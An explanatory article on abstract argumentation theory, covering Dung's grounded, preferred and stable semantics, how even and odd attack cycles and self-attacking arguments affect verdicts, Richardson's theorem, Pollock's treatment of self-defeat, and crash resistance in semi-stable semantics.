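# Circular and self-defeating arguments: even and odd attack cycles and the semantics that handle them

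## How is an exchange of arguments turned into a graph and a verdict?

Abstract argumentation, a field of artificial intelligence and logic, studies which arguments in a dispute can stand, given only which arguments attack which. Most disputes are easy to settle this way. Someone makes a claim, someone objects, someone answers the objection, and a judge works backwards from the last unanswered reply. Disputes are harder to settle when the attacks run in a circle, leaving no last reply to start from, or when an argument undermines itself. The usual rules may then give several verdicts, a verdict that accepts no arguments, or no verdict at all, and since the 1990s researchers have proposed many other rules for such cases.

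The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung gave the field its standard form in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). He reduced a dispute to a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which. This pair, called an argumentation framework, or argument graph for short, is a directed graph with a node for each argument and an arrow for each attack. It leaves out wording, speaker and evidence, so an argument's standing depends only on its position in the graph. Dung took his guiding idea from an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best".

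### Dung's definitions on a chain of three arguments

*Notes on Abstract Argumentation Theory* (Young, 2020) uses an example about a phone bill. Argument c is that Mary does not limit her phone use, so her bill is large. Argument b is that Mary has a speech disorder, so she does limit her phone use. The conclusion of b contradicts an assumption of c, so b attacks c. However, c does not attack b, because the conclusion of c has no bearing on b. A third argument, a, is that the clinic mixed up two patients' files, so there is no reason to think that Mary has a disorder. The resulting graph is a chain in which a attacks b and b attacks c.

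A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. The chain has five such sets: the empty set, {a}, {b}, {c} and {a, c}. This is a weak requirement, since {b} meets it even though a attacks b and nothing in the set attacks a.

A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument. So {a} defends c, because b is the only attacker of c and a attacks b. Nothing defends b, because nothing attacks a. Every set defends a, even the empty set, since a has no attackers to deal with. (Dung's own phrase for a defended argument was "acceptable with respect to" the set.)

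A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. In the chain, the admissible sets are the empty set, {a} and {a, c}. The set {c} is not admissible because b attacks c and c does not attack b.

In this field, a semantics is a rule that determines which sets of arguments in a graph one may accept together. Each such set is called an extension. Three of Dung's semantics matter most here.

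The grounded extension is the cautious choice of which arguments to accept. We build it by starting with the unattacked arguments and repeatedly adding every argument the set defends, until there are no more to add. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set that F maps to itself. On the chain, F(∅) = {a}, F({a}) = {a, c} and F({a, c}) = {a, c}, so the grounded extension is {a, c}. Every graph has exactly one grounded extension, though it may be empty.

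A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. The chain has one, again {a, c}. Every graph has at least one preferred extension, because the empty set is always admissible and every admissible set is contained in a preferred extension.

A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. In the chain, {a, c} is stable because a attacks b, the only argument outside the set. Dung proved that every stable extension is also preferred. Not every preferred extension is stable, and some graphs have no stable extension.

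The three rules had to agree on the chain. Dung showed that they always agree on a single extension when the graph contains no infinite sequence of arguments in which each is attacked by the next. For a finite graph, as Young spells out, this means having no cycle. So in a finite dispute, the choice among these rules can matter only if some of the attacks form a cycle.

### Labels, and acceptance across several extensions

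Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin describe the same verdicts with labels in *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*. Given an extension, its members are accepted, the arguments they attack are rejected, and all other arguments are undecided. In the chain, a and c are accepted and b is rejected. An undecided argument differs from a rejected one because no accepted argument attacks it, though it is also outside the extension.

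Labels also give the easiest way to compute the grounded extension by hand. You first accept every argument that has no attacker and reject every argument that an accepted one attacks. You then accept any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, reject whatever it attacks, and repeat until nothing changes. Any arguments left over are labelled undecided. If nothing outside a cycle attacks it, all its arguments end up undecided, because each has an attacker in the cycle and none can be accepted first.

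When a semantics gives several extensions, we still need a rule for deciding whether a single argument is accepted. Credulous acceptance requires the argument to be in at least one extension, and sceptical acceptance requires it to be in all of them. The two coincide when there is only one extension. When there are several, an argument can be sceptically accepted even if it is not in the grounded extension. Baroni and colleagues give a graph in which a and b attack each other, both attack c, and c attacks d. The grounded extension is empty, but d is sceptically accepted because it is in both preferred extensions, {a, d} and {b, d}. In each one, either a or b defends d by attacking c.

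Baroni and colleagues restrict both notions to cases where at least one extension exists. The restriction matters for stable semantics, because a graph may have no stable extension. Every argument then belongs trivially to "all" of them, and a careless implementation would accept two arguments that attack each other.

### From a transcript to a graph

Dung opens with a three-line exchange in which two people, I and A, whose countries are at war, argue about who is blocking negotiations. I says that his government cannot negotiate with A's because A's government does not recognise it. A replies that I's government does not recognise A's either. I answers that A's government is a terrorist government.

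Each line becomes a node. The first two lines attack each other, since each uses the same reasoning to blame the other side. If the exchange stops there, it is a tie, with an empty grounded extension and two preferred extensions. The third line attacks A's reply by offering a justification for refusing recognition. Nothing attacks the third line, so the grounded extension contains it and I's opening line, which it defends. The final graph contains a cycle but still has a single verdict, because an unattacked argument outside the cycle attacks one of the arguments in it.

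Dung draws an arrow from I's opening line to A's reply because the two positions conflict, even though I's line came first and was hardly an answer to A. Not everyone who builds graphs from debates does this. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) works with 511 arguments from three European Parliament debates of 2006–2008, and its speech arguments may attack or support only arguments that came earlier in the debate. Every arrow then points back in time, so no cycle can form. Under that rule, A's reply in Dung's example has no attacker after two lines, and A wins an exchange that Dung calls a draw.

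Much of the verdict depends on how the graph is drawn, and there are several ways to draw it. *GraphNLI* (2022) represents each well-defined claim in an online debate as a node and connects the nodes with edges marked as attack or support. Dung's framework has no support relation, but there are methods for translating support into attacks. In the DebatePedia data behind *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025), annotations mark whether one argument in a pair supports or attacks the other, and combining the pairs produces the graph. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) extracts the arguments, the relations between them and an initial strength for each argument from raw debate text.

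The simplest graphs come from reply threads. If every reply attacks only the claim it answers, the result is a tree, with the opening claim at the root and the unanswered replies as leaves. *Who has the last word?* (2019) applies Dung's rules to such trees. The leaves are accepted. Working up to the root, each remaining claim is rejected if any accepted reply attacks it and accepted otherwise, so no claim stays undecided. One objection is that an unanswered reply may be an insult that nobody thought worth answering, especially deep in a thread. The paper's answer is that its debates come from Kialo, a debating site whose moderators would not let a discussion sink to that. Moderation deals with insults but does less about polite, weak replies that everyone ignored.

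A tree turns into a graph with cycles in two ways. In the simpler one, a speaker attacks an earlier claim again. Suppose B objects to A's claim, and A answers by restating the claim. If the restatement gets its own node, the graph is still a tree, and A's restatement goes unanswered until B restates the objection. If both utterances of the claim share one node, the claim (a) and the objection (b) attack each other. Young describes cycles as "never-ending" courses of dialogue in which the parties repeat the same arguments. In the dispute trees of *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (2019), a proponent and an opponent take turns attacking along each branch, and when two arguments attack each other, the turns can continue forever.

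The other way is for one claim to appear in two branches. Suppose that in one branch q attacks p, and in another r attacks q and p attacks r. As separate trees, these give definite verdicts: p is rejected in the first, where nothing attacks q, and accepted in the second, where nothing attacks p. The contradiction goes unnoticed because p has two nodes. Once the nodes that carry the same claim are merged, the graph is a cycle in which p attacks r, r attacks q and q attacks p, and all three are undecided.

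Debate corpora can hide attack cycles. *High Quality Real-Time Structured Debate Generation* (2020) collected trees from Kialo, where users occasionally referred to another part of the debate instead of writing a new argument. The researchers copied the text of the other node into the node that referred to it. This is harmless for their purpose of training a model to generate debates, but it could matter a great deal for a verdict. Because only the text is copied, a copy that nobody replied to would count as unanswered, even if the original had been decisively rebutted elsewhere in the tree.

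### Four test graphs

Four small graphs bring out what cycles do to Dung's rules.

| Graph | Attacks | Grounded | Preferred | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mutual rebuttal | a and b attack each other | empty | {a} and {b} | {a} and {b} |
| 2. Three-cycle with a target | a attacks b, b attacks c, c attacks a; b also attacks d | empty | only the empty set | none |
| 3. Self-attacker with a target | s attacks itself and t | empty | only the empty set | none |
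| 4. Tie with an added self-attacker | a and b attack each other; b also attacks s; s attacks itself | empty | {a} and {b} | {b} |

In an ordinary stand-off, two arguments rebut each other. For example, the museum is shut today according to the sign on its door, so the website is wrong (a), but it is open today according to the website, so the sign is wrong (b). Dung's own example is a well-known puzzle about Richard Nixon, who was a Republican and therefore not a pacifist, but also a Quaker and therefore a pacifist. Each argument defends itself by attacking its attacker, so {a} and {b} are both admissible, and each set attacks every argument outside it. Both arguments are credulously accepted, but neither is sceptically accepted. The grounded extension is empty because every argument is attacked.

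Four witnesses illustrate the three-cycle with a target. Anna says that Ben is a liar, Ben says that Carla and Dan are liars, and Carla says that Anna is a liar. The testimonies of Anna, Ben, Carla and Dan are the arguments a, b, c and d. Anna's testimony needs defending against Carla's, but only Ben's attacks Carla's, and Anna's attacks Ben's. Ben's and Carla's testimonies have the same problem. Dan's testimony needs a to defend it against b, but a cannot defend itself. The empty set is therefore the only admissible set and the only preferred extension. There is no stable extension, because any conflict-free set leaves some member of the cycle both outside the set and unattacked by it. Stable semantics therefore gives no verdict, while preferred semantics leaves all four witnesses undecided, including Dan, whose only accuser is also undecided.

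A self-attacking argument that also attacks another argument has the same effect with two arguments. Suppose someone in a meeting says that nothing anyone says in this meeting can be believed, so Tom's cost estimate should be ignored (s). Tom gave his estimate (t) in the same meeting. The remark also applies to itself, so s attacks itself and no conflict-free set can contain it. Only s attacks s, so t has no defence, {t} is not admissible, and both arguments end up undecided. The set {t} is not stable either, because s lies outside it and t does not attack s.

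We can add a self-attacker to the tie in the museum example with a third remark, s, which says that the museum is shut today, so all advice about visiting it today, including this advice, should be ignored. The remark attacks itself, and the website's argument b also attacks it by denying that the museum is shut. Since s attacks neither a nor b, the preferred extensions are still {a} and {b}. Under stable semantics, however, {b} is the only extension, because it attacks both a and s, while {a} does not attack s. This makes b sceptically accepted, so adding s turns the tie into a win for the website even though s itself can never be accepted. Baroni and colleagues discuss a similar graph with a three-cycle in place of the self-attacker, and there too the side that attacks the odd cycle has the only stable extension.

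## Why does it matter whether a cycle is even or odd?

The tie in the museum example has two stable extensions, while the ring of accusations among Anna, Ben and Carla has none. Every argument in both cycles has exactly one attacker, but the cycles differ in length, with two attacks in the museum example and three among the witnesses.

### Labels around a single cycle

In a stable extension, every argument is either accepted or rejected. An argument is accepted if all its attackers are rejected, and rejected if at least one attacker is accepted. When nothing outside a cycle attacks it, each member has a single attacker and must get the opposite label from that attacker. The label therefore flips with every attack around the cycle and must be back at its starting value at the end, which is possible only if the number of attacks is even.

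In a ring of four arguments, w attacks x, x attacks y, y attacks z and z attacks w. If w is accepted, then x is rejected, y is accepted and z is rejected, which is consistent with accepting w. Starting with w rejected also works and gives the opposite labels, so the stable extensions are {w, y} and {x, z}. In a ring of three, where a attacks b, b attacks c and c attacks a, accepting a means rejecting b and accepting c, so a must be rejected. Starting with a rejected leads to the opposite contradiction. An argument that attacks itself is the shortest odd cycle, with only one attack, and it would have to be accepted exactly if it is rejected.

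Preferred extensions may leave arguments undecided, so they need a separate proof. In a lone cycle, an argument's only defender is the attacker of its attacker, two steps back. An admissible set that contains an argument must therefore also contain the one two steps back, then the one two steps before that, and so on. In an even cycle, these steps reach every second argument, and that half of the cycle is admissible. In an odd cycle, they reach every argument, and each argument attacks the next, so only the empty set is admissible. Young gives the same result, with two preferred extensions for an even cycle and only the empty one for an odd cycle.

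Dung says that one argument indirectly attacks another if a path with an odd number of attacks leads from the first to the second, and indirectly defends it if the number is even. Suppose a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks a. The path from a to c has two attacks, so a indirectly defends c, its own attacker. For example, if Anna calls Ben a liar, Ben calls Carla a liar, and Carla calls Anna a liar, then Anna's accusation protects Carla, who is accusing her. In a cycle of n arguments, the path from any argument to its attacker has n − 1 attacks. This number is even when n is odd, so every argument in an odd cycle indirectly defends its own attacker, while every argument in an even cycle indirectly attacks its attacker.

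### Graphs without odd cycles

Graph theorists studied stable extensions long before Dung, under the name of kernels. A kernel is a set of vertices with no arrows between them, such that every vertex outside the set has an arrow into it. These arrows run the opposite way to attacks, so reversing them all turns kernels into stable extensions without changing the length of any cycle. *More on discrete convexity* (2023) traces the idea to Charles Bouton's 1901 analysis of the game of Nim and credits John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern with the general definition in 1944.

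Kernels can also be interpreted in terms of truth, as in *Parity-safe digraphs with countably many ends are kernel-perfect* (2026). Each vertex stands for the sentence "everything I point to is false". The sentences can be consistently labeled true or false exactly when the graph has a kernel, and the true sentences then form a kernel. A vertex that points only to itself is the liar paradox. Two vertices that point only to each other create no paradox, because either sentence can be true if the other is false.

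*Kernels by properly colored paths in arc-colored digraphs* (2017) states in one theorem that a finite graph with no cycle has exactly one kernel, a finite graph with no odd cycle has at least one, and a finite graph with no even cycle has at most one. The second result is Moses Richardson's theorem, usually dated to his 1953 paper, though *An introduction to graph theory* (2023) dates it to 1946.

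Richardson's theorem has a fairly short proof in terms of attacks. We first divide the graph into strongly connected components (SCCs), the largest groups in which a chain of attacks leads from each argument to every other. Because the graph is finite, at least one component has no attackers outside itself. If this component is a single argument, we accept it, because its only possible attacker is itself, and a self-attack would be an odd cycle, which the theorem rules out.

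Otherwise, we can pick any member x and divide the component into two groups, according to whether an even or an odd number of attacks leads from x to each member. No member can belong to both groups, because one of its two routes from x, together with a route back to x, would make a round trip of odd length, and every odd round trip contains an odd cycle. Every attack in the component therefore goes from one group to the other. We can then accept the group that contains x. It is conflict-free, and it attacks every member of the other group, because each of those has an attacker in the component.

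We then delete the accepted arguments and everything they attack, and repeat the procedure on what remains. No remaining argument can attack the accepted ones, because their component had no outside attackers and is now gone. When no arguments remain, the accepted ones form a stable extension. We could have chosen the other camp at any such step, so every component of this kind allows either of two verdicts.

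It follows that preferred and stable extensions coincide in a finite graph without odd cycles. Suppose E is a preferred extension, and we delete E and everything it attacks. The remaining graph, called the reduct, has no odd cycles either, so it has a stable extension T. Nothing in the reduct attacks E, because E would have attacked it back and we would have deleted it. The union of E and T is therefore conflict-free and attacks everything outside it, which makes it stable and hence admissible. But no larger admissible set contains E, because E is preferred, so T is empty. An empty set is stable only if there are no arguments, so the reduct is empty and E is stable.

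Dung reached this result in a different way. He called one argument controversial with respect to another if the first both indirectly attacks and indirectly defends the second. This can happen without a cycle. If p attacks q and r, and q attacks r, then p attacks r directly but also defends it against q. A graph is limited controversial if it has no infinite sequence of arguments in which each is controversial with respect to the one before. Going round an odd cycle once more changes whether a path's length is odd or even, so such a sequence can go round the cycle forever. Young shows that a finite graph is limited controversial exactly when it has no odd cycle.

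Dung's proof starts from an argument A with respect to which no argument is controversial, meaning that none both indirectly attacks and indirectly defends A. If every argument in the graph is attacked, we can add a smallest set of arguments that defends A, then a smallest set that defends those arguments, and so on. Every argument we collect indirectly defends A. If one of them attacked another, it would also indirectly attack A and so be controversial, which we have ruled out. The collection is therefore a non-empty admissible set. Applied to the reduct of a preferred extension, this shows that the extension could be enlarged unless it is already stable.

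Richardson's theorem can fail for infinite graphs. In an example due to the philosopher Stephen Yablo, each sentence in an infinite sequence says that all the later ones are false. If any sentence were true, all the later ones would be false, but then the next one would be true. So they are all false, which makes the first one true. The graph for this example has no cycle and no kernel. *Parity-safe digraphs with countably many ends are kernel-perfect* notes that the theorem still holds for infinite graphs in which each vertex points to only finitely many others. For argument graphs, this means that each argument has finitely many attackers, as in any actual debate.

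### Graphs without even cycles

We need one more of Dung's definitions to see what happens without even cycles. A complete extension is an admissible set that contains every argument it defends. The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension, and the preferred extensions are the largest ones. The museum tie has three complete extensions: the empty set, {a} and {b}.

A finite graph without even cycles has only one complete extension, the grounded one. Suppose there were another, C. It would contain the grounded extension G and at least one further argument x. Since G is complete and does not contain x, it does not defend x, so x has an attacker y that G does not attack. But C defends x, so some z in C attacks y, and z is not in G. The same reasoning applies to z, so we can keep walking backwards, alternating between arguments inside C and arguments outside it. Because the graph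 is finite, we eventually revisit an argument. The part of the walk between the two visits is a cycle, and its length is even because the walk alternates.

An argumentation framework without an even cycle has only one complete extension, the grounded extension. This is therefore also the only preferred extension, and it is stable if it leaves no argument undecided. The three-cycle with a target and the self-attacker with a target contain no even cycle, so their only complete extension is the grounded extension, which is empty.

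Some researchers respond by admitting only graphs without odd cycles. *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Cayrol, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2014) mentions some who do so on the ground that an odd cycle carries counterintuitive information. This guarantees a stable extension, but it seems a severe restriction. Three witnesses can easily accuse one another in a ring, and a judge still has to decide what to make of their testimony. The restriction also excludes many graphs that have stable extensions despite their odd cycles.

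### When an odd cycle does no harm

Suppose an undisputed camera recording shows Anna's testimony to be false. This adds an unattacked argument e that attacks a, while a, b and c still attack one another in a ring. We accept e and reject a. Now b has no accepted attacker, so we accept it and reject c. The set {e, b} is the grounded extension and also the only stable extension. Cayrol and colleagues call adding e a decisive change, because a graph that had no extension, several, or only an empty one now has a single non-empty extension.

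The verdict depends on which member of the ring the new evidence attacks, since the next member along is then accepted. With Dan's testimony d included, evidence against Anna leaves Ben as the only credible witness, because b also attacks d. Evidence against Ben would instead make Carla and Dan credible, and evidence against Carla would make Anna and Dan credible.

More generally, a finite graph has a stable extension exactly if it has an admissible set that attacks at least one argument in every odd cycle. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *When Stable and Preferred Semantics Agree*, credit this criterion to Ringo Baumann and Markus Ulbricht. A stable extension attacks every odd cycle because it is conflict-free, so it cannot contain the whole cycle, and it attacks every argument it does not contain. Conversely, if an admissible set attacks every odd cycle, its reduct has no odd cycles, so the reduct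 has a stable extension by Richardson's theorem. The union of that extension and the admissible set is stable in the whole graph.

The criterion explains the stable semantics' results on all the test graphs with odd cycles. In the graphs where only the empty set is admissible, nothing attacks the odd cycle. In the tie with an added self-attacker, only {b} attacks it.

### Which odd cycle is responsible?

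A graph with no stable extension must contain an odd cycle, but if it contains several, they need not all be responsible for this. In *On Stable Labellings and Odd-Length Cycles in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Schulz asks which cycle has to change before the graph can have a stable extension. A self-attacker is not responsible if an accepted argument attacks it, since it is then rejected.

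One of her examples has two rings of three. In terms of the witnesses, suppose that Dan, whom Ben accuses, now accuses Eva, Eva accuses Finn, and Finn accuses Dan. All six testimonies are undecided. If Ben withdraws his accusation against Carla, nothing attacks her testimony, so we accept Carla and reject Anna, accept Ben and reject Dan, accept Eva and reject Finn. This decides all six testimonies, though the second ring is intact. Changing only the second ring would still leave the first with no consistent labels, so only the first ring is responsible for the undecided testimonies.

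Schulz locates responsible cycles by starting from a semi-stable labelling, which leaves a smallest possible set of arguments undecided. She then looks for a group of undecided arguments in which a chain of attacks leads from each member to every other, and which no undecided argument outside the group attacks. She calls such a group a strongly connected undec part, or SCUP, and the odd cycles inside it are the responsible ones. We can find a SCUP by hand by starting at any undecided argument and repeatedly stepping back to an undecided attacker. From Eva we go back to Dan, then to Ben, and after that we stay in the first ring.

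Repairing only the responsible cycles can save a lot of work. In one of Schulz's graphs, with n + 1 odd cycles, removing one self-attack settles the status of every argument. Her worst case is a row of n self-attackers with an ordinary argument between each one and the next, where every argument attacks the one after it. If we remove the first self-attack, the first argument is accepted and the ordinary argument after it is rejected. The second self-attacker is then responsible, and we end up repairing all n.

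Deleting an attack makes more sense for someone who maintains a knowledge base and suspects an error in it than for a judge, who cannot strike out an accusation because it is inconvenient. But Schulz's definition of a change also covers an attack on the cycle from outside, such as the camera recording. Her method can therefore show a judge which part of a dispute most needs further evidence. Evidence against Eva or Finn would not change the status of Anna, Ben and Carla.

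### Cycles with mutual attacks

An odd cycle can also be harmless without any attack from outside it. Suppose that there is no recording, but Ben retaliates and calls Anna a liar. Then a and b attack each other, b attacks c, and c attacks a. The cycle of three remains, but {b} is now admissible, because b attacks its only attacker, a. It is also stable, since b attacks both a and c, whereas the dispute had no stable verdict before Ben retaliated. Anna's argument a cannot be accepted, because it would have to be defended against c, and the only argument that attacks c is b, which conflicts with a.

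Zhang and Liu use this graph as an example. Its preferred and stable extensions agree, but Dung's condition does not cover it because it has an odd cycle. Their conditions generalise Dung's by varying which paths count. For a chosen set of paths, they relate an argument p to an argument r if the set contains both a path from p to r and a path to r from some argument that p attacks. If the set consists of all paths of even length, this relation is Dung's notion of controversy. The first path makes p an indirect defender of r, and the second, extended to start with p's attack, makes p an indirect attacker of r.

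Dung's theorem then carries over to many other sets of paths. If no argument attacks itself, and there is no endless sequence in which each argument bears this relation to the one before, every preferred extension is stable. The set must roughly allow us to extend a path backwards by two attacks and stay within the set. A smaller set relates fewer pairs of arguments, so the condition on endless sequences is easier to satisfy. Zhang and Liu's main choice is to count only paths made of one-way attacks, which is reasonable because an argument that attacks its attacker back needs no other defender.

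For finite graphs they derive conditions that we can check by looking at cycles:

- Preferred and stable extensions agree if there are no self-attackers and every cycle contains at least one mutual attack. (Zhang and Liu state this as a ban on one-way even cycles, but they let a cycle pass through the same argument repeatedly, so a one-way ring of three walked twice is even and the ban covers it too.)
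- They also agree if every odd cycle contains at least two mutual attacks. Pierre Duchet had a corresponding theorem in 1980.

The first condition has a simple direct proof. Suppose a preferred extension leaves some arguments undecided. We start at one of them and keep stepping back along one-way attacks from other undecided arguments. There are no one-way cycles, so we must eventually reach an argument that attacks all its undecided attackers in return. That argument could be added to the extension, which contradicts the fact that a preferred extension is as large as possible.

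Neither condition covers the camera recording, where the ring consists entirely of one-way attacks. Zhang and Liu give another condition for such cases, which compares the attackers of the same argument. Both e and c attack a. Since b attacks c but nothing attacks e, countering c cannot save a, and we can disregard c's attack on a when looking for cycles. In general, we can disregard an attack if its target has another attacker whose own attackers are only some, or none, of the first attacker's. If no argument attacks itself and no one-way cycle remains after these attacks are removed, preferred and stable extensions agree.

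Work on kernels has produced similar conditions. Langlois and Meunier (2025), in *Revisiting classical results on kernels in digraphs*, extend a theorem by Hortensia Galeana-Sánchez and Víctor Neumann-Lara in which odd cycles are harmless if they have suitable chords, meaning extra arrows between members of the cycle. In a ring of three, their condition requires at least two mutual attacks, so it does not cover Ben's retaliation, which creates only one.

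### How hard is it to check?

These conditions are all sufficient but not necessary, so a graph may fail all of them and still have preferred and stable extensions that agree. An exact test is probably impractical for large graphs. Paul Dunne and Trevor Bench-Capon proved in 2002 that deciding whether the two semantics agree on a finite graph is Π₂ᵖ-complete. This class contains questions of the form "for every X, is there a Y such that ...?", where any given X and Y can be checked quickly. Here the question is whether every admissible set is part of some stable extension. Computer scientists generally believe that the hardest problems in this class are harder than those in NP, which only ask whether there is a solution that can be checked quickly.

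Deciding whether a graph has a stable extension is NP-complete, as Vašek Chvátal showed for kernels in 1973, but checking for odd cycles is easy. We try to split each strongly connected component into two camps so that attacks only run between them, as in the proof of Richardson's theorem. If an attack falls within a camp, the component contains an odd cycle. It is just as easy to test whether every cycle contains a mutual attack. We delete the mutual attacks and check whether any cycle remains. For the chord theorem, however, Langlois and Meunier point out that nobody has published an algorithm for finding the kernels it guarantees, and that it is unclear how hard it is even to check whether a graph meets its condition.

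## Where do self-defeating arguments come from, and how much damage can one do?

Ordinary testimony can produce an argument that attacks itself. The philosopher Pollock gives an example in *Justification and Defeat* (1994), in which a witness called Robert says that the elephant beside him looks pink. People generally tell the truth, so the elephant presumably looks pink, and so it presumably is pink. But we also know that Robert becomes unreliable in the presence of pink elephants, so the conclusion that the elephant is pink gives us a reason to doubt the testimony that led us to it.

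A shorter version is a witness who says that he is unreliable. If we believe him, we should ignore everything he says, including that. If he has also told us the time of the last bus, his claim to be unreliable attacks both itself and his claim about the bus, so the graph is a self-attacking argument with one other target.

Longer odd cycles arise just as easily. In another of Pollock's examples, Jones says that Smith is unreliable, Smith says that Robertson is unreliable, and Robertson says that Jones is unreliable. Smith also says that it is raining. The argument that Smith is unreliable therefore attacks two arguments that rely on his statements, one about Robertson and one about the weather. The graph is the same as the one for Anna, Ben, Carla and Dan, with the rain in Dan's place.

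We could find out from someone else whether Robert is reliable, but no fact could settle the liar sentence, "this sentence is false", because it is true exactly if it is false.

Logic programs can contain the same loop, in a rule of the form "p if not p", where "not p" means that the program cannot derive p. Suppose a staff rota has the rule that Kim works on Sunday if nothing puts Kim on the Sunday shift. If we assume Kim is off, the rule puts Kim on. If we assume Kim is on, the rule no longer applies, and nothing else puts Kim on. A solution, called a stable model or answer set, must be exactly what the rules derive when we assume it, so this program has none. If the rules were instead that Kim works if Lee does not and Lee works if Kim does not, there would be two solutions, as in any tie between two arguments.

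### Pollock's treatment of self-defeat

Pollock's graphs contain more detail than Dung's. Each node is a single step of inference, linked to the steps it rests on, and a separate set of links shows which nodes defeat which. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny a step's conclusion. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion. An object's looking red is a reason to think it is red, and red light shining on the object weakens that reason without showing that the object has some other colour. The witness examples all involve undercutting, since an unreliable witness may still be right.

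Pollock calls a node self-defeating if, among the node and the steps it rests on, one defeats another. We can then ask which step of a self-defeating argument to give up, which Dung's graphs cannot express.

Pollock's first answer was to give up only the self-defeating node. This works badly in Robert's case, where that node is the conclusion that the elephant is pink and that Robert is unreliable around pink elephants. We would reject this conjunction while still accepting both of the claims it joins. Pollock thinks we should instead give up the earlier claim that the elephant looks pink.

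His final proposal does this without any special rule for self-defeat. A status assignment labels nodes as defeated or undefeated under two conditions:

- A node is undefeated exactly if everything it rests on is undefeated and all its defeaters are defeated.
- A node is defeated exactly if something it rests on is defeated or one of its defeaters is undefeated.

A status assignment may leave nodes unlabelled, but only if we cannot consistently label any more of them. Pollock allowed this because neither Robert's testimony nor the ring of three witnesses can be labelled completely. We are justified in believing a conclusion if every status assignment labels it undefeated. In both examples the disputed nodes stay unlabelled, so we are not justified in believing that the elephant looks pink or that it is raining.

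He kept this analysis in his 1995 book *Cognitive Carpentry* and built it into OSCAR, his automated reasoner. A chapter of his OSCAR manual, *The Theoretical Basis*, illustrates it with a lottery. We read in a newspaper that a fair lottery has a million tickets, one of which will win. Each ticket is overwhelmingly likely to lose, so we infer that it will. Together, these million conclusions imply that no ticket will win, which contradicts the newspaper report. Surely we should still believe the report. Each of the million status assignments rejects the conclusion that a particular ticket will lose and accepts the other 999,999. The argument against the report depends on all million conclusions, so it fails in every assignment, and we can keep believing the report.

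Pollock wanted rings of witnesses to be treated the same whatever their length, writing that "it should make no difference that the defeat cycle is of odd length". His definition only partly achieves this. In a plain graph of attacks, his two conditions and the requirement to assign as many labels as possible together give exactly the preferred extensions, which are sensitive to a ring's length.

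Baroni and Giacomin, in *A Recursive Approach to Argumentation*, show the difference with a variant of his example. Suppose Ben accuses Dan, who says that the shop is open, and nobody accuses Greta, who says that it is shut. If Ben belongs to a ring of three accusers, Dan has no defence against him, while Greta can defend herself against Dan. The only preferred extension contains Greta's testimony alone, so she wins. With a ring of four, there are three preferred extensions, including one in which Ben is discredited and Dan is right about the shop, so nobody wins. Baroni and Giacomin consider the number of witnesses irrelevant, and a fourth accuser does seem to have no bearing on whether the shop is open.

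### How a contradiction attacks an unrelated claim

Self-defeat would be a minor nuisance if it affected only the arguments involved. Pollock worried about it because it can spread, and his simplest example of this begins with an ordinary disagreement. Say Smith reports that it is raining and Jones that it is not. Meanwhile, the timetable gives us reason to believe that a train leaves at nine. In classical logic we can then argue as follows:

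1. It is raining, according to Smith.
2. So it is raining or the train does not leave at nine. (A statement implies any "or" statement that contains it.)
3. It is not raining, according to Jones.
4. So the train does not leave at nine.

The same four steps lead to the denial of any claim, not only one about trains, so a single disagreement about the weather produces an attack on every conclusion that is open to challenge.

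In the attack graph, let r be Smith's report, n Jones's report, x the four-step argument and t the argument from the timetable. The two reports attack each other, and both attack x, because x relies on both of them. x attacks t, but in Pollock's system t does not attack x, because the last step of x is deductive and defeaters apply only to defeasible steps. Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty and we cannot even rely on the timetable. The preferred extensions are {r, t} and {n, t}. Both contain t, since whichever report we accept defeats x. Status assignments also let us accept t, because no assignment accepts both reports.

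The rescue fails if Smith and Jones each add that they themselves are unreliable. Each confession attacks itself and the speaker's own weather report. Nothing defeats the confessions, so neither report can be accepted, and neither can be rejected on the strength of the other. The four-step argument x is then undecided, and so is t. We have lost the train because two people ran themselves down and disagreed about the rain. (One such confession would not be enough. If only Smith makes it, we believe Jones, reject Smith's report, and x fails with it.)

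### Crash resistance and non-interference

Caminada, Carnielli and Dunne turn the worry into precise requirements in *Semi-Stable Semantics*. They consider any system of reasoning that takes a set of formulas F and returns Cn(F), a set of possible sets of conclusions. For an argument graph, F lists the arguments and attacks, and Cn(F) contains the extensions. Two inputs are disjoint if they share no basic sentences, which for graphs means they share no arguments.

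A system satisfies non-interference if, for any disjoint inputs F₁ and F₂, adding one never changes the results about the other. Formally, the parts of Cn(F₁ ∪ F₂) about F₁ must equal Cn(F₁), and likewise for F₂.

An input F₁ is contaminating if Cn(F₁ ∪ F₂) = Cn(F₁) for every F₂ disjoint from it, so adding unrelated material never changes the output. F₁ must also leave some basic sentences unused, or there would be nothing unrelated to add. A system is crash resistant if it has no contaminating inputs. The name comes from operating systems, some of which let one faulty program crash all the others.

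Classical logic fails both requirements. From {p, ¬p} we can derive everything, with or without the unrelated premise q. Stable semantics also fails both, because of a single self-attacking argument.

A hospital database, the kind of application Caminada and colleagues have in mind, might hold files on two patients. The first patient's file contains one argument, s, that all the notes in this file are worthless, including this one. The second patient's file contains an argument for giving penicillin, k, and an argument that the patient is allergic to it, m, which attacks k. The second file alone has one stable extension, {m}, so the patient should not get penicillin. If we evaluate both files together, they have no stable extension, because s attacks itself and nothing else attacks it. We lose the verdict on the allergy and would lose any other verdict in the same way, so the first file is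 contaminating.

Under preferred semantics, the first file has no effect on the second, because whether a set defends its members depends only on the arguments that attack them. The only preferred extension is {m}. Semi-stable semantics, Caminada and colleagues' own remedy, also gives {m}.

Caminada and colleagues prove that non-interference implies crash resistance in any system where, for every set of basic sentences, two inputs using exactly those sentences give different results. Suppose such a system had a contaminating input F₁. Some two inputs that use only the remaining sentences give different results. Adding F₁ to either one would produce the same result, so F₁ must have changed the result of at least one of them, which violates non-interference.

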